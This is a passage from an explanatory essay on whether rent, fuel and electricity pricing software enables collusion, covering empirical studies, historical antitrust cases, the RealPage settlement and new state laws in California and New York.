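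The evidence that competitors learned about each other's overrides is stronger, but much of it involves landlords talking directly to each other. RealPage's own reports were less specific. Cushman & Wakefield's director of revenue management told a property owner that RealPage anonymized the lease data in one of its products because of "potential pricing collusion". At the user group meeting in May 2021, the RealPage employee gave only a general figure for the growth in acceptance of recommended prices, which would reassure landlords who complied without identifying those who didn't.

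Landlords also shared information with each other directly. In September 2020, Greystar's director told Camden's director how Greystar approached accepting YieldStar's rents and when it used concessions. A year later, a Cortland property manager phoned two competitors for the rents on their larger apartments before deciding what to do about YieldStar's recommendations. The manager could have used that information to undercut them, so such calls don't prove that landlords were enforcing anything. But they show that landlords who were free to refuse a recommendation did not always decide independently.

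RealPage's records could provide more direct evidence of its motives than these anecdotes do. For each refusal, the company had the recommended rent, the rent the manager wanted and the manager's written reason. An investigator could check whether advisers challenged rent cuts more often than equally large increases, especially cuts that were likely to raise the client's own revenue. Harrington's (2024) adoption test, described earlier, does not require these records.

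## What rents, fuel prices and electricity bids show

Pricing software can raise prices without collusion by forecasting demand better than a manager does. RealPage's defenders say this explains what happened to apartment rents, and researchers have to rule it out before they can blame collusion.

### The efficiency defence

A landlord who wants the most profit lowers the rent when demand falls, because an empty apartment earns nothing. The R Street Institute's *The Arguments Against RealPage Aren't Real, Part Two* argues that pricing software gives landlords information they would otherwise lack, which makes them more willing to raise or lower rents.

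A PYMNTS article explains why better forecasts might lower rents on average. A landlord who is unsure about next month's demand has a reason to keep an apartment empty, in case a tenant who will pay more turns up. A more certain forecast weakens that reason, so landlords fill more apartments at lower rents. The article concludes that the federal settlement, which limits RealPage to data at least 12 months old, removes a downward pressure on rents.

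Zúñiga (2024), in *A Primer (and Some Questions) About the RealPage Antitrust Case*, compares price recommendations to Uber's higher fares on busy nights, which bring out more drivers. A recommendation to raise or lower the rent can help owners and tenants find each other sooner. Zúñiga still thinks the case looks bad for RealPage, and notes that software could let landlords run a cartel when there would otherwise be too many of them to organise.

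Defenders also argue that RealPage is too small to run a cartel. R Street puts its share at 7% of rents nationally and about 30% in major metropolitan areas. RealPage's June 2024 reply to its critics relied chiefly on its market penetration, according to Reason's *RealPage Conspiracy Theories* (2024). R Street adds that two thirds of the company's data are public and that customers can have the rest removed from the calculation. R Street's *The Arguments Against RealPage Aren't Real: Part Three* attributes rising rents mainly to a housing shortage.

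Some of these arguments are weak. R Street points out that rents are lower in Dallas and Phoenix than in San Francisco and Los Angeles, although RealPage's clients own more apartments in the first two cities. Those cities differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the software's effect. R Street's *The Arguments Against RealPage Aren't Real, Part One* also repeats a claim that RealPage's customers have no contact with one another, but the emails and user group meetings in the government's complaint contradict it.

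The 7% figure is also misleading. It counts rented houses and small buildings, which RealPage's software is not designed for, and it appears to leave out LRO. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that landlords used one of RealPage's programs for nearly a quarter of apartments in buildings with five or more units in 2023. Tenants also look for apartments in particular places, where the share can be far higher. In Irvine, California, companies that used pricing software managed 72 of the 78 apartment buildings in one large dataset.

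The argument about falling rents is stronger and testable. If the software helps landlords follow the market, its users should charge less than their neighbours in a slump.

### Rents in the recession and the recovery

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to record by hand which pricing software apartment management companies adopted, and when. They matched this list with yearly asking rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, and a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments had the software. All 20 of the largest management companies had adopted it. The programs YieldStar and LRO had similar market shares until RealPage bought LRO from the Rainmaker Group in December 2017.

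Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that adopted the software with buildings in the same metropolitan area and rent bracket that never did.

| Year | Rent at buildings with the software, compared with similar buildings | Difference in occupancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 higher |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 lower |

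In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, a building with the software charged about $55 less on a $1,500 apartment than one without it. The gap was wider in areas where unemployment rose more. This is good evidence for the efficiency defence, because a cartel would not charge less than its competitors in a slump. The evidence that the lower rents filled more apartments is weaker, because the gain in occupancy that year was too small to distinguish from chance.

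R Street quotes this study's finding about the recession, apparently from an earlier version, but not the rest. From about 2013, buildings with the software charged more than similar buildings without it and had more empty apartments. Better forecasting could explain that too. In a recovery, managers without software are slow to notice that demand has returned, so they charge too little and fill their buildings. Collusion would produce the same pattern, so comparing users with non-users in good years can't distinguish it from better forecasting.

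### Neighbourhoods where more landlords use the same program

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked only at buildings that used the software and asked whether their rents depended on how many neighbouring buildings used the same program. If the software only improves forecasts, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more buildings adopt it. In a recovery, for example, fewer neighbours would be undercharging, so each user would face more demand, charge more and fill more apartments. If its users are colluding, rents should rise and occupancy should fall, because a larger group can raise rents with less risk of losing tenants to outsiders.

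An increase of 50 percentage points in a program's share of a neighbourhood was associated with rents about 2% higher and occupancy 2 percentage points lower among YieldStar users. Among LRO users, rents were 3.6% higher and occupancy was 2.8 percentage points lower. The share of neighbours using the rival program made no clear difference to rents. When Calder-Wang and Kim used ZIP codes, which cover larger areas, the link to rents stayed clear for LRO but not for YieldStar.

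Higher costs could produce the same result without collusion. If buildings became more expensive to run in the neighbourhoods where a program was spreading, landlords there would charge more and rent out fewer apartments. Ruling this out requires a test that accounts for costs outsiders can't see.

### Whose profit the rents maximise

The worked example of sellers A and B shows how such a test can work. Suppose both charge 60 and, unlike before, each unit costs them something to supply. A price of 60 implies a unit cost of 40 if they are competing and 20 if they are maximising their joint profit, so the price alone can't show which they are doing.

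Suppose the same two sellers also operate in a second town, where their costs are the same but demand is stronger, so the 100 in each seller's formula becomes 120. Competing sellers with a cost of 40 would charge 66.7 there, and colluding sellers with a cost of 20 would charge 70. If the price there is 70, a researcher can conclude that collusion fits better without knowing the true cost. The method needs something that changes the sellers' markups (the gap between price and cost) but not their costs.

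Calder-Wang and Kim applied this logic to more than 11,000 buildings in ten metropolitan areas. They compared buildings by how closely their rivals resembled them in age, class and number of bedrooms, rather than using a second town, since a building with many close rivals can't charge much above cost. They first estimated that a building loses about 3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose about 1.3% of their tenants overall. Most tenants who leave move to rentals outside the data, such as houses and small buildings, which limits what even a perfect cartel could gain.

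The test then checked whether the rents fit better with each owner maximising its own profit or with all users of a program maximising their combined profit. A positive score means combined profit fits better, and a score above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Landlords tested | Score for maximising combined profit |
|---|---|
| YieldStar users, 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
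| Users of both programs as one group, 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| YieldStar users cooperating with LRO users, 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

Rents therefore fit joint-profit pricing among users of the same program, but there is no good evidence of cooperation between users of rival programs. The first two results held when Calder-Wang and Kim treated all buildings under one management company as if they had a single owner. The test only ranks the two explanations, and partial cooperation also fitted better than competition, so the scores don't show that landlords reached the full joint-profit price.

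If landlords using the software coordinated their rents, the markup was about $25 a month higher per apartment in 2019 than under competition, or 1.4% of the average rent. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total for 4.2 million apartments nationwide at about $1.5 billion a year, but this is an arithmetic error, since $25 a month comes to $1.26 billion. The estimate would be too high if landlords cooperated only partly, and too low if landlords without the software also raised their rents after their neighbours did.

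### An older program and a simpler one

The data end in 2019, so landlords were pricing as if they were cooperating before RealPage announced AI Revenue Management, the version with machine learning, in February 2020. If the programs had been learning to collude with any rival, YieldStar's users should also have cooperated with LRO's, but the test found no clear sign of that. The software's capabilities may still have played a smaller part, because both programs forecast demand, which a landlord without one would have had to do by hand.

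The result for LRO also fits poorly with the shared-data view, because LRO's users mostly typed in rivals' rents themselves. If shared data explained the link between rents and neighbours' software, that link should be stronger among YieldStar users. The estimated link was larger among LRO users, although the figures are too imprecise to rank the two. However, the government's description of LRO dates from after RealPage bought it, and Rainmaker may have handled data differently in the years the test covers.

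Both groups had a common supplier, and that could be enough to push rents towards the joint-profit level. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways one program could do this. Someone may have written the goal into the code. The program may have treated each landlord as if it had no competitors, or used past data in a way that underestimated how much tenants care about rent. Errors like the last two can happen without pooled data, as when A and B reached 50 by mistake.

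Pressure to comply is harder to assess. The study counts a building as a user if its management company had bought the software, whether or not the staff followed its recommendations. It has no acceptance rates for individual buildings. It cites a press report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations, about twice the national rate in the government's complaint. The complaint's detailed account of pressure concerns RealPage's own staff, who had nothing to do with LRO before RealPage bought it.

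The purchase put nearly all users under one supplier, but RealPage kept the two programs running separately, so it did not really test the effect of combining them. Calder-Wang and Kim found no effect on rents or occupancy in the following year, even where the two programs had split the market evenly. Sharing an owner did not by itself bring the two groups of landlords together.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the software's code, and they say their results cannot show how the coordination arose or whether it was legal. They use "coordination" to mean only that rents look as they would if the software's users maximised their profits together. They suggest a result like theirs could justify an investigation.

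### The White House estimate

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, gave a much larger figure. It estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost renters in the affected apartments $70 a month, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

The estimate measures what coordination would cost if it existed, but isn't evidence that it did. As the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains, the economists assumed that landlords with the same software were already maximising their combined profit, inferred the landlords' costs from that assumption, and then calculated what they would charge if they competed. Suppose A and B in the worked example really are competing, with a price of 60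 and a cost of 40. With this method, the economists would infer a cost of 20, calculate a competitive price of 46.7 and wrongly attribute the remaining 13.3 to collusion.

The Council stated the assumption openly and justified it with an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so the two figures are not independent. For each metropolitan area, the Council had only one rent figure and one usage figure per program. It called its results informative about the size of the average cost but not precise.

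### Petrol stations in Germany

German filling stations must publish their prices, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses those prices to study what happened next. A 2023 article with the same title, by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarises the later results.

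Nobody publishes which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from how often a station changes its price in a day, how fast it reacts to rivals, and how strongly it responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them from the summer of 2017. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

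Adopting pricing software raised stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the station's costs, by about 15%. The pattern across markets fits the efficiency defence badly, because better forecasts should help a station whether or not it has local competitors, and whatever software those competitors use. Margins rose only where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. For a station earning 10 cents a litre, that would add nearly 4 cents.

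Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, while its response to price increases didn't change. The study's method partly produces this result, because the researchers used fast reaction to rivals as one sign that a station had adopted the software. But that doesn't explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts.

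The petrol study is the best field evidence for the capability view. Suppliers advertised programs that learn from their own results and said most customers ran them without human intervention, so pressure on staff to accept recommendations can't explain much. The stations' prices were public, so no one had to pool them privately. But a simple rule is enough to match price cuts quickly, so the study can't show that the programs learned anything.

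Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. Harrington notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov don't know whether the stations in a given market used the same program, and recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand.

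### Batteries that hold back

Electricity bidding allows a more direct test because researchers can see every offer. Australia's National Electricity Market holds an auction every five minutes. Each battery offers amounts of energy at up to ten prices. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and pays every accepted bidder the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. A battery's owner sets goals and limits, such as how much risk to take, and bidding software calculates and submits the offers.

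Eschenbaum used public sources to link 42 batteries to 11 software providers. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of that capacity. To test whether these programs serve each owner separately, Eschenbaum looked for batteries with unsold energy offered just above the auction's clearing price. He lowered the price of 10%, 25% or 50% of an offer to the clearing price and reran the auction with software that closely reproduces the operator's calculation. He then calculated the owner's extra profit, allowing for the value of keeping the energy until later, and the loss to other batteries from the lower market price.

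Suppose the extra sale would have earned the owner $100 and cost rival owners with the same software $130. An owner who cared only about their own profit would have made the sale. Holding back makes sense only to someone who counts at least 77 cents of every dollar those rivals lose. Eschenbaum repeated this calculation for nearly 50,000 altered offers, most of them in the energy auctions between 4 and 10 p.m., and estimated the weight on rivals' losses that best explained the sales the batteries did not make.

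Where one provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the clearing price, that weight was close to 1, as if the software maximised its clients' combined profit. Below 30%, there was no sign of this behaviour. Above 70%, one owner usually held most of the provider's batteries, which left too few cases to test. Eschenbaum also replaced the batteries on the same software with 500 comparable groups on other software, and none explained the restraint as well as the original group.

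The estimated cost to consumers is small, about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, though the estimate counts only one battery changing its offers at a time. Owners may instead be holding back because of private costs or contracts that make selling less attractive than it looks. In most cases these would have to be implausibly large to explain the restraint, but for Fluence's batteries at shares of 30% to 40%, a hidden cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour would be enough.

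Bidding every five minutes within a battery's physical limits takes capable software. That alone doesn't explain the pattern, because batteries on other suppliers' programs had capable software too, and the test tied the restraint to clients of the same supplier. Shared private data could contribute, since providers receive live readings from their clients' batteries. Eschenbaum infers from the complexity of the bids that owners rarely override the software, although he has no count of how often they do. This leaves little room for the screens and advisers that matter on the institutional view, but it fits the idea of a common supplier well. The program appeared to serve each owner separately when its market share was small and to serve them jointly when its share was larger.

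## How the law has treated go-betweens, from letters to software

Competitors used go-betweens, some of whom worked by post, long before anyone sold pricing software. The cases involving them show how much competitors can coordinate with almost no computing. The rules that now apply to pricing software show which part of the arrangement judges, prosecutors and legislators consider dangerous.

### Letters, lumber and a cap on discounts

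In July 1934 the manager of Interstate Circuit, which ran leading cinemas in several Texas cities, wrote to eight film distributors. Cheaper cinemas were showing the same films after his had shown them. He said he would keep showing the distributors' films only if they made the cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and stop showing the films in double bills. Each letter listed all eight addressees, so every distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand.

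The distributors imposed the new terms in several cities. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the letter with one another, but in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because they knew the letter invited joint action and went along with it. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have risked losing business to the other seven, so complying made sense only if the rest complied too.

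The hardwood mills' "Open Competition Plan" was closer to RealPage's nightly data feed. Under the plan, 365 companies that together produced about a third of American hardwood sent their trade association copies of all their orders every day, as well as price lists and monthly figures on stocks and output. The association's statistician sent back a weekly list of sales, with letters warning against overproduction. Members could charge what they liked, but the association could audit their reports and expelled those who stopped sending them.

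In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), a majority of the Supreme Court inferred from the reports, letters and meetings that the members had agreed to restrict competition. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that most mills were small and remote and needed market information that nobody else was collecting. RealPage's defenders now make much the same argument about landlords.

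Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States*, the Court allowed another association to circulate average costs and past sales without identifying the companies. From the 1990s, federal guidance for health care turned this distinction into a checklist. The Department of Justice and the FTC normally left an exchange of prices alone if a third party ran it, the figures were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. Lawyers in other industries relied on the checklist too. Using a go-between made an exchange legally safer until the Department withdrew the guidance in 2023.

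The airlines' go-between handled public information. Eight airlines filed their fares with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which sent every change to all of them daily. The government sued in 1992, alleging that an airline would file an increase that took effect in a couple of weeks, wait to see whether rivals filed the same one, and withdraw it if they didn't. In the worked example, a seller that raises its price alone from 33.3 to 50 loses 556 in every period until the other follows. An airline that announced an increase in advance could find out whether rivals would follow without losing any passengers. The settlements barred the airlines from announcing most increases in advance, but they could still see one another's current fares.

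In Lithuania, about thirty travel agencies sold holidays through a booking platform called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% limit on online discounts, and changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined in the collusion, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the limit to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. The court also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

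This case fits the institutional view best, since the go-between pooled no data and the program calculated nothing. A limit in the settings that was tedious to get around was enough for collusion.

The American company Agri Stats collects prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sends them detailed comparisons. The Department of Justice sued it in 2023, alleging that processors could often work out which competitor a supposedly anonymous figure belonged to, and used the reports to see where they could charge more. Agri Stats sold the reports to processors but withheld them from meat buyers. The two sides settled the case in 2026.

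| Go-between | Data | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate Circuit | None beyond the list of addressees | A threat to stop showing a distributor's films |
| Hardwood association | Every order, daily, plus stocks and output | Audits, expulsion for not reporting, letters and meetings |
| Airline Tariff Publishing Company | Public fares, including future ones | Rivals' visible reactions |
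| E-TURAS | None | A cap on discounts and extra steps to exceed it |
| Agri Stats | Processors' private prices, costs and output | No duty to follow the reports, but only processors that contributed data received them |

### What software adds

Pricing software differs from earlier go-betweens most obviously in scale, speed and detail, because it can serve hundreds of competitors, update daily and price individual units. The lumber plan already had hundreds of members and daily reports, although it sent summaries back only once a week. A weekly summary may be fast enough to sustain collusion. In the worked example, with permanent retaliation, a delay of seven daily periods raises the required δ from 0.53 to 0.91. Even the higher threshold is easy to meet, because only a business in serious trouble would value tomorrow's profit at nine tenths of today's or less.

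A mill received a list of other people's sales and had to work out its own price. Agri Stats' clients had detailed figures but still had to turn them into prices. The main advance with RealPage is that a client receives a finished price for each apartment and lease length. A building with 20 vacant apartments and 12 lease lengths has 240 prices to set, and its neighbours have different apartments. A human cartel would struggle to negotiate all of those prices or check whether anyone was cheating on them.

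So software lets an old arrangement work for complicated products. This gives the capability view limited support, because someone has to process the data. But ordinary regression can do that, and none of the older go-betweens needed a program that learned to collude.

### Two appeals courts and one product

Guests of hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same Cendyn software, and both trial judges dismissed the claims. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts decided different questions.

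The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and argued on appeal only that the licences between Cendyn and the individual hotels restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The licences left the hotels free to choose their prices, and the guests did not allege that the software passed confidential information between hotels. Competitors may buy the same advice if each decides independently. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

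The Atlantic City guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi* kept their claim that the hotels had an agreement with one another, which lawyers call the "rim" joining the spokes. The trial judge found no rim, partly because the hotels had signed up over fourteen years and the complaint did not explain how the software combined their data. The appeals judges thought it was enough to allege that each hotel knew its rivals were supplying live private data, and that all of them kept using prices derived from it. They reasoned that guests could hardly explain a proprietary program before seeing any of the company's documents, and that when each hotel joined mattered little because the alleged conspiracy consisted of using the software together from 2018.

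| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's licence restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another |
| Private data | No alleged sharing between hotels | Alleged pooling of live prices and occupancy |
| Following recommendations | Hotels free to refuse | Alleged 90% acceptance, with obstacles to refusing |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case returned to the trial court |

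The hotels in both cities could override the software. But the Atlantic City complaint alleges that prices loaded automatically, that only selected staff could override them, that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so, and that Cendyn reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances". The judges added that competitors can be fixing prices even if they do not always charge the agreed ones, but that a complaint might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

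They also found it suspicious that the hotels did not cut room rates as rooms emptied, even though a casino earns money from guests after they check in. If every customer of A and B in the worked example also loses 20 in the casino, the competitive price of a room falls from 33.3 to 20, while the joint-profit price falls only from 50 to 40. Casino-hotels therefore have a strong reason to compete on room rates and a lot to gain by agreeing not to.

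The price evidence is weaker. The complaint says that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. American consumer prices rose by about 14% over that period, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals would not undercut them. But sellers in a market with few competitors can have that confidence without an agreement, as the judges acknowledge elsewhere in the opinion. At this stage, the judges only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible.

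The judges in *Cornish-Adebiyi* discuss artificial intelligence at length. They suggest that recent advances could have made collusion possible years after some of the hotels had bought the software, and they also cite research finding that better forecasts increase the temptation to undercut. They did not need to choose between these ideas, because they expressly made no assumption about how Cendyn's program works. Their reasoning is based on the pooled data and the hotels' compliance, and it would apply just as well to the "guy named Bob" in the comparison they quote from Ohlhausen.

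ICLE had asked the judges whether filling stations that used the same spreadsheet formula would now be breaking the law. The judges answered that the guests alleged much more than a shared formula. A spreadsheet does not collect every station's private prices or automatically set the prices at the pumps.

### "Software cannot launder collusion"

Two months before the Third Circuit ruled, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, said in *Old Crime, New Code* that "software cannot launder collusion." In his view, prosecutors' concern is that competitors replace independent decisions with shared private information, and it "has never been the math".

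Glad calls the agreement among competitors "the hinge" of these cases. If there is one, prosecutors can treat the arrangement as price fixing that is illegal in itself, which makes criminal charges possible. Glad thinks competitors can form such an agreement by taking part in a system that they understand will use their private data to set one another's prices. He does not say they must also promise to charge the recommended price. His view resembles *Interstate Circuit* but goes further than Hovenkamp's, which would treat the arrangement as price fixing only if competitors committed to following the recommendations.

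In the speech, Glad also rejects the excuse that the institutional view describes, calling "the model did it" only "the beginning of the next question". Glad places intent in the human decision to contribute to the system and rely on it. In Glad's view, someone who leaves the pricing to a program remains responsible for knowingly using it to do what they could not lawfully do directly.

Software may still protect colluders by making an agreement harder to prove. Glad expects the opposite, because programs leave logs and timestamps, and the engineers, data scientists and sales staff who can see how the system works might report it. In January 2026 the Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower $1 million for information about bid rigging in online car auctions. The RealPage complaint, with its training slides and chat messages, supports Glad's point about records. But records of a program's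 calculations are less useful if nobody told it to collude.

Glad also considers whether a large language model could be a hub. Two competitors might give the same model private data, knowing that its developer trains on what users type and that the model's advice to one could then draw on the other's data. This seems an unlikely route to a cartel, because businesses can usually buy access on terms that exclude such training, and a general model would be a poor way to learn what a particular neighbour charged last week. A supplier that builds a pricing service on a language model and feeds it all its clients' data would be much closer to RealPage.

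Glad's speech does not bind courts, and he said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges. When he spoke, the trial courts were divided. A Seattle judge had allowed renters to argue that using software from another supplier, Yardi, was illegal in itself, while the judges in both Cendyn cases had dismissed the claims. The Third Circuit has since set aside one of those dismissals.

### The RealPage judgment

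The Department of Justice published the terms of its settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

| Subject | Main term | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from other owners' buildings, with narrow exceptions | Data |
| Training the models | Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases | Data |
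| Location | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state | Data |
| Market surveys | No new surveys of landlords' private rents or occupancy for pricing | Data |
| Refusals | No obstacles to refusing a recommendation and no rewards for accepting one | Pressure |
| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own limits | Pressure |
| Guardrails | Recommendations may go as far below the market range as above it | Design |
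| Sold-out mode | Only the building's own information may determine the rent | Design |
| User meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies, or of market trends based on private data | Contact between competitors |

The judgment distinguishes between training a model and running it. When the software recommends a rent, it may use the building's own records and public information, such as advertised rents. In training, RealPage may use older private data from many owners, but it may use their rents for only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. A model trained on year-old data that distinguishes only between states can't reflect a discount that a particular neighbour started offering this week.

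An exception covers new buildings, which lack the history the software needs. If the client has no comparable building of its own, RealPage may use records from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area and only until the new building has two years of data. It may not use the same outside records for competing owners in one area, nor the same demand curve if it invents one without private data. This restriction comes closest to addressing the danger of a common supplier, since two neighbouring owners using an identical curve could end up with similar rents even if neither had shared anything.

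The judgment does not remove that danger. RealPage may still advise competing landlords who share its trained models. The judgment makes it harder for RealPage to recommend joint-profit prices, because it limits the data, requires balanced guardrails and protects landlords' freedom to refuse its recommendations. But it doesn't require RealPage to treat each landlord as a separate client when choosing what the program should maximise.

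Enforcement partly fills this gap. According to the Department of Justice, a court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. RealPage's pricing advisers must attest under penalty of perjury that they have not shared private data. The government can also inspect the source code, and an inspector could use this access to test the program in the way Calvano and colleagues recommend.

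The definition of model training covers simple regression and machine learning. RealPage can use a model of any size, run it on any number of computers and change its recommendations as often as it likes.

### Settlements and open cases

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. They won nearly $360 million in settlements, according to Strupp, which is large for an antitrust case but small beside the estimated harm. Calder-Wang and Kim's corrected estimate is $1.26 billion for one year, so the settlements would cover about three and a half months of that harm, or about five weeks under the White House's higher estimate. Both estimates assume coordination that no court has found, and settlements are normally lower than the damages claimed because the plaintiffs might have lost.

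The renters' settlements also limit what some states can still win. A judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may seek civil fines and court orders, but not damages on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the District's jury trial date of 29 March 2027.

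In North Carolina, RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states disagree. The state's attorney general told WSOC-TV that North Carolina's case was still active after the judge approved the federal deal. Several landlords have settled separately. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026), and Greystar reached a deal of the same size with a group of states. The Department of Justice filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026.

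Because the defendants have settled before trial, no court has yet decided whether landlords using RealPage had an agreement, or how much the software raised rents. A state case that reaches trial could produce the first finding on either question.

### California targets coercion

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, "including a computer, software, or other technology", that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition could therefore cover a clerk's method of calculating recommended rents by hand from neighbours' price lists.

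Using such a method is not in itself illegal. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, conduct that California's competition law already covered. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the recommended price. This second ban is new, and it would let a state act against a supplier without proving that competitors agreed with each other.

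The law does not define coercion. Threatening to drop a client that refuses recommendations would be a strong case. Making refusal take longer than acceptance would be a weaker one, because the client can still refuse. Much of the pressure the government describes at RealPage falls between the two, as does the scoring of overrides alleged in Atlantic City. California's courts will have to decide how tedious software can make refusal before it counts as coercion.

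AB 325 also makes it easier to sue under California's competition law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. That could matter more than the ban on coercion, since outsiders can rarely see a supplier's data or its clients' settings before a court orders the companies to hand over documents.

### New York targets the recommendation

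In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms that coordinate landlords, according to Multifamily Dive. The law applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning it collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more owners or managers, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* explains that a third party may not use an algorithm to do what competing landlords could not do directly. This is close to Ohlhausen's test, except that the go-between is a software company instead of a person named Bob.

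Both suppliers and landlords can be liable. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly following recommendations from such software. Programs that use only one landlord's own data are generally safe, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). A very advanced model trained on one large landlord's leases would therefore generally be lawful, but a supplier could break the law by recommending rents based on a simple average of two competitors' rents.

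The law is broader than the federal judgment because its definition does not require the data to be private, so it may also cover software that recommends rents from advertised prices. It also doesn't require coercion or evidence that landlords agreed on anything. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means the law covers software that a landlord might use to compete.

RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that barred landlords from setting rents by following such recommendations. She held that the recommendations were commercial speech even though software produced them (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). A state can restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose,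 and Caproni thought RealPage would probably show that this one did not.

The judge called the decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked her to reconsider. RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

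If other courts follow her reasoning, they will have to decide whether a suggested price is advice or part of an unlawful arrangement. Bans on agreeing to follow a price, or on coercing someone into doing so, are easier to defend because they concern conduct rather than speech. A rule limited to private data would at least be narrower than New York's. Free speech law may therefore lead legislators to favour rules based on the institutional and shared-data views, even if a common supplier can raise prices without coercion or private data.

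### Whether any rule limits computing

None of these rules limits a program's processing power, the size or type of its model, or the amount of training it may receive.

| Rule | Data | Coercion | Design | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on agreements | Private data can help to prove an agreement | Not required, but pressure to comply can be evidence | No specific rule | No limit |
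| RealPage judgment | Strict limits on competitors' private data | Bans obstacles to refusal and rewards for acceptance | Requires balanced guardrails | No limit |
| California's AB 325 | Covers only methods that use competitors' data | Bans coercing others to adopt a price | No specific rule | No limit, and a computer isn't necessary |
| New York's rent law | Covers data from two or more owners or managers | Not required | Bans following a coordinating program's recommendations, a provision now blocked | No limit |

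New York's ban applies only where there is some computation, but the amount does not matter. All of these rules allow a seller to run the most capable learning program available on its own data, even if its rivals do the same. If the capability view is right and such programs learn to collude using public prices, the existing rules mostly do not cover them, because tacit collusion is usually lawful.

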